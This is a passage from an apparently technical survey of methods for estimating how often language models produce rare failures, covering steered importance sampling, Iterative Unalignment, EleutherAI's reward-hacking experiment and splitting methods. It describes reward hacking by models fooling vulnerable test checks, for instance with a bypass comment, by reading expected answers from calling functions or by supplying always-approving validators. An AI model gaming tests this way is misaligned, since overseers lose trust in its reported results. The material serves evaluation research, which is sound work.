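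Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but it also moves the proposal further from the target model and makes the weights more uneven. Angell and colleagues use two techniques to limit this:

- *Mixing* takes a weighted average of the steered and original models' probabilities at every token. If the original model has a share of 10%, no single factor in the weight can exceed 10. The product over a long answer can still be enormous, unlike in a defensive mixture, which bounds the weight of the whole rollout.
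- *Switching* writes the first few tokens with the steered model and the rest with the original. After the switch every factor is exactly 1, so the weight stops changing however long the answer is. This suits refusals, because a model that has started to comply with a request will often continue.

The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point define a family of proposals. Angell and colleagues chose among them using the *cross-entropy method*, a standard technique for rare events.

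### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for the proposal closest to the ideal q*, as measured by KL(q* ‖ q). Although q* is unknown, the part of this divergence that depends on the choice of proposal is

−(1/p) · Σ π(y) · I(y) · log q(y)

The factor 1/p is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect which is best. The evaluator can estimate the rest by importance sampling, using m rollouts from some earlier proposal, and choose the candidate q that maximises

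(1/m) · Σ w(yᵢ) · I(yᵢ) · log q(yᵢ)

where the weights are those of the earlier proposal. In other words, she fits the new proposal to the exploits she has already found, counting each one in proportion to its weight.

If the evaluator has not found any exploits, the sum is zero for every candidate proposal. When the rare event is a score exceeding a threshold, the classical solution is to temporarily lower the threshold until a fixed share of her samples exceed it, fit a proposal to those samples, then sample again and raise the threshold.

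The method can converge on one route and ignore another. Owen demonstrates this with two independent standard normal variables, using ten rounds of 1,000 samples. The method works when the rare event is that both variables exceed 6, because there is only one region to find. If the event is instead that at least one of them exceeds 6, there are two equally likely regions. The proposal moves towards one of them, so the estimate is about half the true probability.

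Angell and colleagues had only three settings to choose, so they could compare all the candidate proposals on a grid. They generated each answer with randomly chosen settings, then calculated how likely each candidate was to produce the harmful answers they had found. This takes one pass through the model per answer and no new sampling. They did this on 10% of the requests and used the best proposal for all 313.

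### How well steering worked

With 1,000 samples per request, the importance-sampling estimates mostly agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 plain samples would include a harmful answer only 5% of the time. The method also worked for the milder faults of flattery and invented facts, on 20 ordinary questions each. Its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

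The comparison is weakest for the rarest harmful answers, where the method would be most useful. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 samples contain about one harmful answer on average, so agreement with that count is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Some published estimates are far lower. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting harmful answers in any feasible number of samples.

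Angell and colleagues checked some of the high estimates. For each request, they took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and drew 200 answers to it directly from the target model. The observed rates were in line with the estimates. This does not validate the low estimates, because a very low estimate could mean either that the target model almost never gives a harmful answer or that its harmful answers are of a kind the steered model rarely produces.

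The method also depends on having examples. The steering direction comes from prompts that the model already handles in contrasting ways, and the selection step needs some harmful answers to score. An evaluator studying an exploit that nobody has seen yet would have neither the prompts nor the answers.

### Iterative Unalignment

*Iterative Unalignment*, a method developed by Yang and colleagues, can train a proposal before the rare event has appeared. It starts with a copy of the target model and gradually changes its weights, guided by a *surrogate*, a score that gives useful feedback even on harmless rollouts. If the event is that a certain word appears in the text, the surrogate is the log-probability that the model assigns to that word, averaged over every position. This average can rise long before the model writes the word.

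Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of 128 outputs from the current proposal.
2. Calculate each output's importance weight and check whether the event occurred.
3. Score every output as S − λR, where S is the surrogate, R is a penalty for departing from the target model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Change the proposal's weights slightly in the direction that raises the average score.
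5. Adjust λ.

Training stops after 300 steps. The evaluator then draws fresh outputs from the final proposal and applies the ordinary importance-sampling formula. This estimate does not use the surrogate, so a poor surrogate can increase the variance but does not bias the result, provided that the proposal gives every route some probability.

A good surrogate is high for every version of the event. If it is low for one route, training may neglect that route and recreate the two-route problem. A surrogate that is also high for some harmless outputs only wastes samples. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command, since the failure cannot occur without it. Choosing a surrogate is harder for the coding agent, because writing to test.py is necessary for route A but not for route B. A surrogate based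 on that write would lead to exactly the proposal in the example.

**The penalty.** R adds up, over every position in the output, the divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

R = Σ over positions [ Σ over tokens u: q(u) · log( q(u) / π(u) ) ]

Its average is the *reverse* Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ π), which averages over the proposal's rollouts rather than the target model's. Training could instead reduce χ², which appears in the variance, but a batch drawn from the proposal cannot measure χ² reliably. In the two-route example, almost all of the χ² of 40,000 comes from route B, so 99% of batches of 1,000 rollouts would give an estimate near zero. The reverse divergence is 5.1, and almost any batch gives about that value. A proposal with the same exploit rate and the right proportions of the two routes would have a divergence of 3.9, so minimising the penalty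 pushes training towards those proportions. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty cannot recover a route that the surrogate consistently neglects.

**The strength of the penalty.** If λ is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few ways of producing the event, and the estimates come out far too low. If it is too large, the event stays rare. The best value changes during training, so the method adjusts λ after every batch:

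new λ = λ · exp( 0.01 · (target − observed effective share) )

The effective share is the effective sample size divided by the number of samples. When it falls below the target, the weights are too uneven and λ increases. While fewer than 10% of outputs contain the event, the calculation uses the whole batch with a target of 0.5%. After that, it uses only the outputs that contain the event, with a target of 10%. As described above, the effective share can be high even when the proposal undersamples a route, and Yang and colleagues treat it only as a rough guide for setting λ.

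### Results on rare words

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events, with probabilities down to about 1 in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Of these events, 246 required a particular token to appear anywhere in the output, 63 used a profanity classifier, and ten required three tokens to appear together. The outputs were 10 to 50 tokens long and always continued the same prompt, which for GPT-2 was "Once upon a time". The reference probabilities for these events are accurate enough to check the estimates against.

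For single tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, on 50-token outputs from GPT-2, Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples from the trained proposal to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time. Plain sampling needed 92 million, about 84,000 times as many. Including training, the method took about 37 minutes of computing on one graphics processor, against 25 days for plain sampling, which reduces the gain to about 950-fold.

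Gemma-2 also showed large gains, but its errors were generally larger than GPT-2's at the same output length. For ten-token outputs in the same probability range, it needed about 1,400 samples, compared with 350 for GPT-2. Yang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2's vocabulary, which is about five times larger, may be part of the reason.

Optimising the proposal with gradients seems to have mattered. Choosing steering vectors with the cross-entropy method instead gave substantial gains on some ten-token events but none on the 50-token ones. A version closer to the classical method, which counts each sample by its weight, hardly made the events more common.

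The results were weaker for combinations of tokens. Some of these events required three tokens in a fixed order, with gaps allowed, and others accepted any order. The table gives the samples needed for the same accuracy on ten-token outputs. A gain below 1 means plain sampling needed fewer samples.

| Tokens required | Probability | Plain samples | Samples after training | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
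|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and (in order) | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.02 |
| the, was, village (in order) | 1 in 170,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect (in order) | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |
| the, was, village (any order) | 1 in 12,000 | 37,162 | 640 | 58 | 0.6 |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 196 | 11 |

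Training a proposal wastes compute when the event is common enough to count in plain samples. For "the", "was" and "and" in order, it took about 60 times as much compute as plain sampling. For these three-token events, the method began to need less compute than plain sampling at a probability somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The any-order events show a smaller gain partly because they are more common than the ordered versions, which leaves less room for improvement. They are also harder to estimate, even at similar rarity. The event "the, was, connect" in any order is slightly rarer than "the, was, village" in order, but its gain in samples is five times smaller. Three tokens can appear in six orders, and the proposal has to give enough probability to all of them. An exploit that an agent can reach in several ways presents the same difficulty.

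### From rare words to reward exploits

Word events are much easier to estimate than agent failures because the surrogate measures the event almost directly. The model outputs the probability of the word at every position, but no such number exists for "passes the tests without solving the problem". Yang and colleagues ran a small test of what happens when the surrogate and the event do not match. They trained a proposal to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate events that accepted other words as alternatives or required additional ones. The error grew in both cases. For reward exploits, alternative words are the more worrying case, since they correspond to an agent having routes that the evaluator has not thought of.

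The longest outputs in these experiments were 50 tokens, while a coding agent may write thousands in a single rollout. Iterative Unalignment kept its importance weights from becoming extreme as outputs grew from 10 tokens to 50, possibly because the penalty applies at every position. The experiments do not show whether this would hold for a rollout a hundred times longer that includes tool calls and test results.

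The cost per task is another obstacle. The method trains a separate proposal for each event and prompt, using 38,400 outputs each time. At the $5 to $50 per agent run that Thaman estimates, training on one coding task would cost between $192,000 and $1.9 million, and the result would be p(x) for that task alone. To estimate p for tasks drawn from D, an evaluator would need a proposal that works across them. Angell and colleagues used one proposal for all their requests, but those were single questions with the same kind of failure.

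Both methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a proposal. It samples only from the original model and shifts the budget towards unfinished outputs that look more likely to reach the event, but it also uses the model's internal representations to identify them.

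## Importance sampling tested on reward exploits

Importance sampling worked well on rare words and fairly well on harmful answers. In 2026 EleutherAI tested it on reward exploits, using a model that was gradually learning to cheat on coding problems. The team also counted exploits in ordinary rollouts throughout training, so most of the estimates can be compared with a measured rate. When exploits were still rare, the estimates were up to 100,000 times too low.

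### Problems with planted loopholes

The team used 1,200 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a vulnerable check, which one type of exploit can fool, and a secure check. A rollout counts as an exploit if its program passes the vulnerable check and fails the secure one. One vulnerable check skips every test if the program contains the comment BYPASS_VERIFICATION_CHECK. Another leaves the expected answers in memory, where a program can find them by inspecting the functions that called it. The problem statements contain hints about the loopholes, presented as specifications, logs or debugging output. The team kept only problems that DeepSeek's V3 model had failed to solve, so honest solutions are hard to find.

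In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI's team first tried reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the rewards its own rollouts earn. Models from the Qwen 3 family learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. For the importance-sampling experiment, the team switched to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on examples of exploits and saved copies, called *checkpoints*, during training. They reserved ten types of exploit for testing, but one passage of the write-up describes training on the test problems instead, so it is unclear how far the model generalised to new exploits. The exploit rate rose from 0.03% at checkpoint 1 to 61% at checkpoint 228.

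### Borrowed reasoning

GPT-OSS-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, so EleutherAI assumed that it would usually plan a rare exploit before carrying it out. A good proposal would therefore start with natural-sounding reasoning about the exploit. To get this reasoning, the team fine-tuned another copy of the model, the *donor*, on the test problems paired with exploiting programs and no reasoning. When the donor reasoned before answering, it still exploited the check about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally showed that it intended to. Because the fine-tuning did not train the donor's reasoning directly, the team expected that reasoning to stay close to the original model's. They call this method *reasoning interpolation*.

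In each rollout, the target model receives the first few words of the donor's reasoning (the prefix) and writes the rest itself. The estimate for one task is

estimate = (1/m) · Σ I(yᵢ) · π(zᵢ) / q(zᵢ)

where m is the number of rollouts, zᵢ is the prefix of rollout yᵢ, and π(z) and q(z) are the probabilities of the prefix under the target model and the donor. Only the prefix needs a weight, because the target model writes everything after it. The estimate for a type of exploit is the average over its tasks.

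Longer prefixes produce more exploits, but the target model is less likely to write them. At checkpoint 1, 4.1% of rollouts with a five-word prefix contained an exploit, compared with 18.6% of those with a 100-word prefix. The target model's probability of writing a typical prefix fell from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 10⁶³. The donor's probabilities also shrink with length, so the importance weights are less extreme than these figures, but the weights still become much more uneven as prefixes get longer.

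The team also tried prefixes from other models. Those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were typically about 400,000 times less likely under the target model at a length of five words, and only 0.5% of them led to exploits. Prefixes from a fine-tuned Qwen model led to exploits almost as often as the donor's (3.8%) but were even less natural than Claude's.

### Estimates against counts

The table compares the estimates from the donor's prefixes with the rates counted in ordinary rollouts.

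| Checkpoint | Estimate | Counted rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.00029 | 97,000 times too low |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0030 | 60 times too low |
| 15 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0045 | 90,000 times too low |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 35 times too low |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 5.5 times too low |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 4 times too high |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 times too high |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 times too high |

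The errors here are calculated by dividing the published rates. For checkpoints 6 and 25, the ratios EleutherAI printed are ten times smaller than the calculated ones, so either the published rates or the printed ratios probably contain a misprint.

The counted rate at checkpoint 1 is based on only two exploits in around 10,000 attempts, but sampling error is far too small to explain the gap. If the attempts were independent, the lower end of the 95% interval would be about 2.4 in 100,000, still 8,000 times the estimate.

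The early estimates also moved erratically. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell at least a hundredfold while the counted rate rose by half. Each early estimate depended on one to ten successful exploits with very different weights. The formula is unbiased, but as in the two-route example, most samples miss the exploits that would contribute most to the average.

The last three estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability. This can happen because the weights average 1 over all possible prefixes but can average much more in a small sample. For example, two exploits with weights of 0.2 and 3.8 give an estimate of 2. The team generated only one to three rollouts for each combination of problem, checkpoint and prefix length, so a few large weights could easily dominate the estimate. They also used only donor reasoning that had led to an exploit and did not account for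 this selection in q. On the problems they checked, the correction would have been a factor of 0.78 to 1.24, too small to explain a fourfold overestimate.

### Accidental and deliberate exploits

To find out what the estimates had missed, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind the counted exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
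|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits looked accidental because ordinary reasoning happened to end in a program that fooled the check. For instance, a model might copy the bypass comment because the disguised hint made it look like a requirement. By checkpoint 44, most exploits looked deliberate. The donor's reasoning often turned to the exploit within its first four words, so it steered the target model away from the ordinary reasoning that led to most early exploits.

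Accidental exploits explain only part of the error. At checkpoint 15, 37.5% of exploits contained one of the words, so the rate of these exploits alone was about 0.0017, more than 30,000 times the estimate. In half of them, the first such word appeared at least 74% of the way through, so they probably began much like honest attempts. The donor's prefixes covered neither these nor the accidental exploits well.

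A word search cannot prove that an exploit was accidental. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* describes models trained by reinforcement learning that often used simple exploits without mentioning them, because the exploits needed no reasoning. Models that rarely hacked mentioned the exploits even less, and the paper suggests they may have hacked only by coincidence. In one setting, a model is rewarded for choosing a wrong multiple-choice answer that a hint points to, and a model that gets the question wrong will sometimes choose that answer without using the hint.

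An evaluator could include accidental exploits by mixing ordinary rollouts into the proposal distribution, but those exploits would appear no more often than in plain sampling. EleutherAI proposes using reinforcement learning to find prefixes that are natural and likely to produce exploits, an approach similar to the propensity bound that Chowdhury, Schwettman and Steinhardt developed.

### Exploits that emerged late

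Four types of exploit did not appear in the counts until checkpoint 25. They include inspecting the calling functions for the answers and supplying a validator that always approves the program. The four types generally need more elaborate code than the early types, so a model is less likely to produce them by accident.

The estimates for these types were better. At checkpoint 25, the estimate was 0.00081 and the counted rate was 0.00099. At checkpoint 44, the estimate was a fifth of the counted rate, and after that it stayed within a factor of about 2.3 of it.

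This is weak evidence that the method works for deliberate exploits. The counted rate at checkpoint 25 corresponds to about four exploits in 4,000 attempts. The estimates at the four checkpoints up to and including that one were 1.7 × 10⁻¹², 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ and 8.1 × 10⁻⁴. They varied by orders of magnitude, so the close agreement at checkpoint 25 could be luck. The first three estimates are consistent with seeing no exploits, but so is almost any small number. EleutherAI also chose these four types because the counts showed no early exploits for them, which excludes the cases where the estimates had been worst.

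### Predicting which exploits emerge

An estimate that is far too low could still be useful if it rises before exploits become common. EleutherAI tested whether the trend in its estimates over the first two or three checkpoints could predict which types of exploit would exceed a rate of 10% later in training. For each type, the team fitted a line to the estimates against the log of the checkpoint number and used the slope as the prediction score.

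The measure of success was the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen exploit type that emerged has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Reasoning interpolation scored 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. Prefixes from the Qwen donor scored 0.63 and 0.82, and Claude's scored 0.27 and 0.52.

The team considers this task too easy. There were only 16 cases, each pairing a type of exploit with a particular model. The exploit emerged in six cases and not in the other ten, but eight of those ten came from control models trained on unrelated data. A score that only reflected whether a model had been trained on exploits would always rank the six above those eight. If it ranked the six against the remaining two at random, its AUC would average 0.90, the same as the result at the earlier cutoff. The perfect AUC at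 the later cutoff also required ranking those two below all six, which would happen by chance one time in 28.

The published comparison also leaves out the trend in plain counts. The counted rate had already risen tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6, so counting might have predicted the outcome just as well.

### Early signs in reinforcement learning

Later studies have looked for early signs of exploits in real reinforcement learning runs. They measure the starting rates by simply counting exploits, so they test early prediction but not reasoning interpolation.

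Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems with another model as the judge. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of 14 kinds of junk answer, such as a lone brace, and how often the judge accepted it. A junk answer took hold in 12 of the main runs. The product of the two rates, which they call *exposure*, identified the first one to take hold in all 12 runs, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in only six.

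However, Lyu and colleagues first had to add the junk answers to the model's fine-tuning data. The original model had produced only 19 junk answers in 174,760 responses and did not learn to exploit the judge within 300 training steps. With the junk answers added, 4,000 plain samples were enough to measure the rates that mattered, so the prediction did not depend on estimating a very rare event.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a simpler experiment, in which a model writing stories about a forest received a hidden bonus reward for using a particular word. "Midnight" rose from 1.6% of stories to half of them in 18 steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to 48% in 100 steps and was still climbing. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. But with 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" would have appeared in about 20 stories over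 those 100 steps even if training had not made it more common. So the experiment does not contradict the argument that a run is probably safe if the expected number of exploits in the whole run is far below one.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and found that a model with a higher initial exploit rate could take longer to reach the point where half its rollouts were exploits. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model, then used it to predict when a larger model would reach that point under eight new training recipes. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for a prediction from five real runs of each recipe.

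Their results also suggest why an estimate of deliberate exploits might predict better than a count of all exploits, deliberate or not. In one environment, the model could earn full reward by passing only the example tests shown in the prompt. Programs that did this were often just faulty attempts to solve the problem. Clear cases of hardcoded answers were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated training. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) studies a related precursor, a model's learned ability to predict what the reward will accept.

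### Judging a new policy from old logs

A company already using one policy may want to know how a replacement would behave before running it. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates this from the old policy's logged rollouts. It often uses importance sampling, with the old policy as the proposal and the new one as the target. Because the logs already exist, the evaluator cannot choose a better proposal.

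*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026) applies this method to a model with 0.5 billion parameters playing Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green tiles mark letters in the right place and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The flawed reward gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. The author certified a policy as a hacker if it earned more of this reward than the starting model but did worse on a score for solving games quickly.

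After seven reinforcement learning runs failed to produce a reward-hacking model, the author trained models to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. One solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53% for the starting model, but took longer, so counting only solved games would have made it look like an improvement.

The logs contained 2,000 games by an honest policy that chose a random word 15% of the time. This gave each of the 156 allowed words a probability of at least about 1 in 1,000, so the proposal covered every possible guess. But a single guess could have a weight of around 1,000, and the weights multiply over a game. The table gives estimates of the average flawed reward, not the exploit rate. They are *self-normalised*, meaning the author divided the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of games.

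| New policy | Effective sample size as a share of 2,000 games | Estimated reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, slightly retrained | 64% | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, but not a hacker | 48% | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Worse player | 12% | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Much better player | 3% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Mild hacker | under 0.5% | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more games | under 0.5% | 0.507 | 0.524 |
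| Severe hacker | under 0.5% | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The logs lost coverage for all three reward-hacking policies tested. Two of the estimates were still close, but with so few effective games, nothing in the logs could have shown which ones were accurate. An estimator without self-normalisation gave 0.194 and 0.250 for those two policies, less than half the actual reward.

A policy can have low coverage without hacking. The much better player also fell below the author's 5% reliability threshold, because it played differently from the old policy. The author then compared one hacker with an honest policy whose weights had a similar variance, and none of six diagnostics passed a test, fixed in advance, for detecting hacking specifically. The share of a policy's guesses that the old policy would almost never have made looked more promising. It was 15% to 16% for the hackers and at most 5% for the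 policies the author classed as benign. But it was also 12% for a policy that was no longer certified as a hacker after repeat runs showed no real drop in the score for fast solving.

The author ran each off-policy evaluation with only one random seed, and all the hacking policies had learned to exploit the same flawed reward. Wordle makes the calculation unusually easy because a game has at most six guesses and the probability of every allowed word is known exactly.

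## Splitting a rare exploit into likelier stages

In *splitting*, the evaluator pauses rollouts partway through, copies the ones that have come closest to an exploit, and lets the copies continue. Importance sampling makes exploits common by altering the policy, but splitting takes every action from the target policy, so there are no importance weights to grow out of control over thousands of tokens. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) traces the idea to the 1950s, when researchers used it to study particle transmission and the shapes of polymer molecules.

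Suppose that every exploit has to pass through stages A₁ to A_K in order, and that the last stage is the exploit itself. The exploit rate is then a product of conditional probabilities:

p = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A_K given the stage before it)

For the coding agent, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could be split into five stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of being reached from the one before. The evaluator starts 1,000 rollouts, and about 100 reach the first stage. She copies these until she has 1,000 again, runs them towards the second stage, and repeats the process for the remaining stages. To estimate the exploit's probability, she multiplies together the fractions of rollouts that reached each of the five stages.

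If the stages are independent, their relative variances approximately add up. With N rollouts at each stage and a probability pₖ of passing stage k, the relative standard error r is given by

r² ≈ Σ (1 − pₖ) / (N · pₖ) = 5 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1) = 0.045

so r is about 21%. Plain sampling would need 1/(p · r²), or about 2.2 million rollouts, for the same error. Splitting takes 5,000, and most of those start partway through.

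For a given number of stages, the error is smallest when they are all equally likely. The number of stages matters less, since stages with a probability of 1 in 2 or 1 in 5 would change the variance by less than a quarter on the same total budget.

### Ranking, discarding and copying

Evaluators rarely know in advance where to put the stages. *Adaptive multilevel splitting*, also known as subset simulation, places them during the run. It needs a *progress score*, a number that measures how close an unfinished or harmless rollout is to the exploit. Starting with N samples from the original distribution, the algorithm repeats four steps:

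1. Rank the samples by progress score and set a new level that only the top tenth exceed.
2. Discard the samples below the level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N samples again.
4. Refresh the copies so that they differ from one another but stay above the level.

The run ends when the level reaches the score that defines the exploit. If that takes m completed rounds and a fraction f of the last population are exploits, the estimate is 0.1^m × f.

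Copies of an unfinished rollout diverge on their own, because the policy makes different random choices as each one continues. Copies of a finished object, such as an image with noise added, need small random changes to make them differ. The algorithm accepts or rejects each change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which keeps the samples distributed according to the original distribution restricted to scores above the level. This is a form of *Markov chain* sampling, in which each new sample is a modification of the last.

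The 21% error applies to an idealised version in which every refreshed copy is independent of its parent. Cérou and Guyader proved that, for large N, choosing the levels during the run gives the same variance as placing them optimally in advance. But related copies increase the variance, so 21% is a lower bound on the error. The increase is large when a few survivors are much more likely than the others to reach the exploit and refreshing does not even out their chances.

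The estimate is unbiased only if refreshing is perfect and the score is continuous. A score with few possible values, such as the number of files edited, produces ties, so the algorithm may not be able to keep exactly a tenth of the samples.

### From particles to neural networks

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) brought adaptive splitting to machine learning in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*. They estimated how often random noise of a limited size would change an image classifier's answer. Their progress score was the network's highest output for any wrong class minus its output for the right one. The score rises above zero exactly when the classifier makes a mistake, and for every image the classifier still gets right, it measures how close the classifier is to a mistake.

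Another test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether a failure is possible, had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Splitting with 10,000 samples per level found violations of all 172 and of none of the others. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest, even with 10 billion random inputs. Where violations were common enough to count, the two methods agreed. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

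Refreshing the samples takes most of the computation. Webb and colleagues gave each sample 1,000 Metropolis–Hastings steps per level, so an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would take about 40 million network evaluations. The ideal error would be 6.7%, which plain sampling could match with 22 million evaluations. Splitting with these settings saves computation only for rarer events. At 1 in 100 million, it would take about 70 million evaluations, against 14 billion for plain sampling. On the collision network, 100 steps did nearly as well as 1,000, but images with more pixels needed more steps.

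If the event is impossible, the algorithm never finishes, because the level keeps moving towards a threshold it cannot reach. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. The true probability may still be above zero, since the samples may have missed a small region where the network fails.

### Runaway answers from closed models

Splitting needs only samples and scores, so it can work on models whose internals are hidden. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often random prompts make a model write extremely long answers. They generated the prompts by converting random points in a 200-dimensional space into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small open model. Nearby points tend to give similar prompts, so small random steps can make the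 copies differ without changing their prompts much.

Answer length is an unusually good progress score. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the levels rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, then 2,243, then the target of 6,000. The estimated probability of reaching the target was 2.3 in 10,000, based on 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same budget would find about one such answer on average.

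Eshra and colleagues checked four estimates for open models against plain counts, and most individual runs gave estimates within the counts' 95% intervals. They do not claim that their estimates are accurate for much rarer events. They also acknowledge that ties can bias the estimates, for example when several answers have the same length.

The estimates depend heavily on the distribution of prompts. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some results by up to a factor of 100. The prompts are also unlike anything most users would write, and Claude's provider blocked 73% of them with a safety filter.

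### Keeping the unpromising rollouts

Adaptive splitting discards low-scoring rollouts, so an exploit that starts with a low score can disappear from the estimate. *Weighted Ensemble*, which Liu and colleagues adapted from molecular simulation, keeps some rollouts at every level of progress. Each of the N rollouts starts with a weight of 1/N. At a series of checkpoints, the algorithm does the following:

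- **Propagation.** The target model extends every unfinished answer by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
- **Binning.** The algorithm groups answers that seem to have a similar chance of reaching the event.
- **Resampling.** It gives every occupied bin about the same number of answers. Within a bin, it draws parents at random in proportion to their weights, then divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies.

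The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers in which the event occurred.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 coding rollouts have opened test.py by the first checkpoint. These form one bin with a total weight of 0.01, and the other 990 form a second with a total weight of 0.99. After resampling, each bin has 500 rollouts, with a weight of 0.00002 each in the first bin and about 0.002 each in the second. The evaluator now has 50 times as many rollouts that have opened the test file, each with a fiftieth of the original weight.

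The estimate is unbiased however the algorithm chooses the bins. If a bin has total weight W and gets n copies, a parent with weight w receives n · w/W of them on average. Each copy has weight W/n, so a parent's copies have a total weight of w on average. Even random bins don't bias the estimate, although they make it less precise.

Ideally, bins would group answers by their true chance of reaching the event. Liu and colleagues first grouped them by the score that defines the event, but that score predicts the outcome poorly early on, because the beginning of a story that turns toxic may look harmless. Their hybrid version groups answers by the model's internal representations at first and switches to the score at a later checkpoint.

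### How much Weighted Ensemble gains

Liu and colleagues compared Weighted Ensemble with two methods that shift sampling towards the event: the steering method of Angell and colleagues, and *twisted sequential Monte Carlo*. The second method also resamples unfinished answers, but guides them with a learned function called the twist. The ideal twist is the probability that the event will follow from a given beginning. Using it would make the surviving beginnings resemble those of answers in which the event happens. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) developed this approach for language models and for targets that depend only on the finished text. Yang and colleagues point out that learning a twist for a yes-or-no event requires examples of the event, which may be too rare to collect.

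The first test used a toxicity classifier to score the output of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. For one prompt, about 1.24 in 100,000 plain samples were toxic enough to count. Liu and colleagues gave each method 14,336 samples per run and report results over 40 runs.

| Method | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation, per 100,000 | Efficiency (plain sampling = 1) |
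|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, calculated | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Weighted Ensemble, best hybrid shown | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| Steering | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 0.5 |

Liu and colleagues did not report efficiencies for the last two methods, but the same formula gives the figures in the table. An efficiency of 2.2 means plain sampling would need 2.2 times as many samples to reach the same variance. The gain is modest and depends on the internal representation, since another hybrid, based on a different layer, did no better than plain sampling.

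Bad bins are worse than none because resampling deletes some answers and duplicates others at every checkpoint. Many of the finished answers therefore share a beginning, and the toxic ones arrive in clusters. Random bins have this drawback without any benefit, and about 91% of the runs that used them returned zero.

The best hybrid estimated a rate of zero in only 3% of runs, whereas plain sampling with the same budget would do so in 84%. But the standard deviation of the hybrid's estimates is larger than the true rate, so a single run could easily be several times too high or too low. Another hybrid's mean was within 1% of the reference rate, which must be partly luck, because the standard error of that mean is about 26% and the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million.

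In the second test, Llama-3.1-8B received harmful requests. Each method had 1,024 samples per run and five runs.

| Type of request | Rate in 10,000 plain samples | Hybrid Weighted Ensemble, mean and standard deviation | Calculated standard deviation of plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.2% ± 0.5% | 0.5% |
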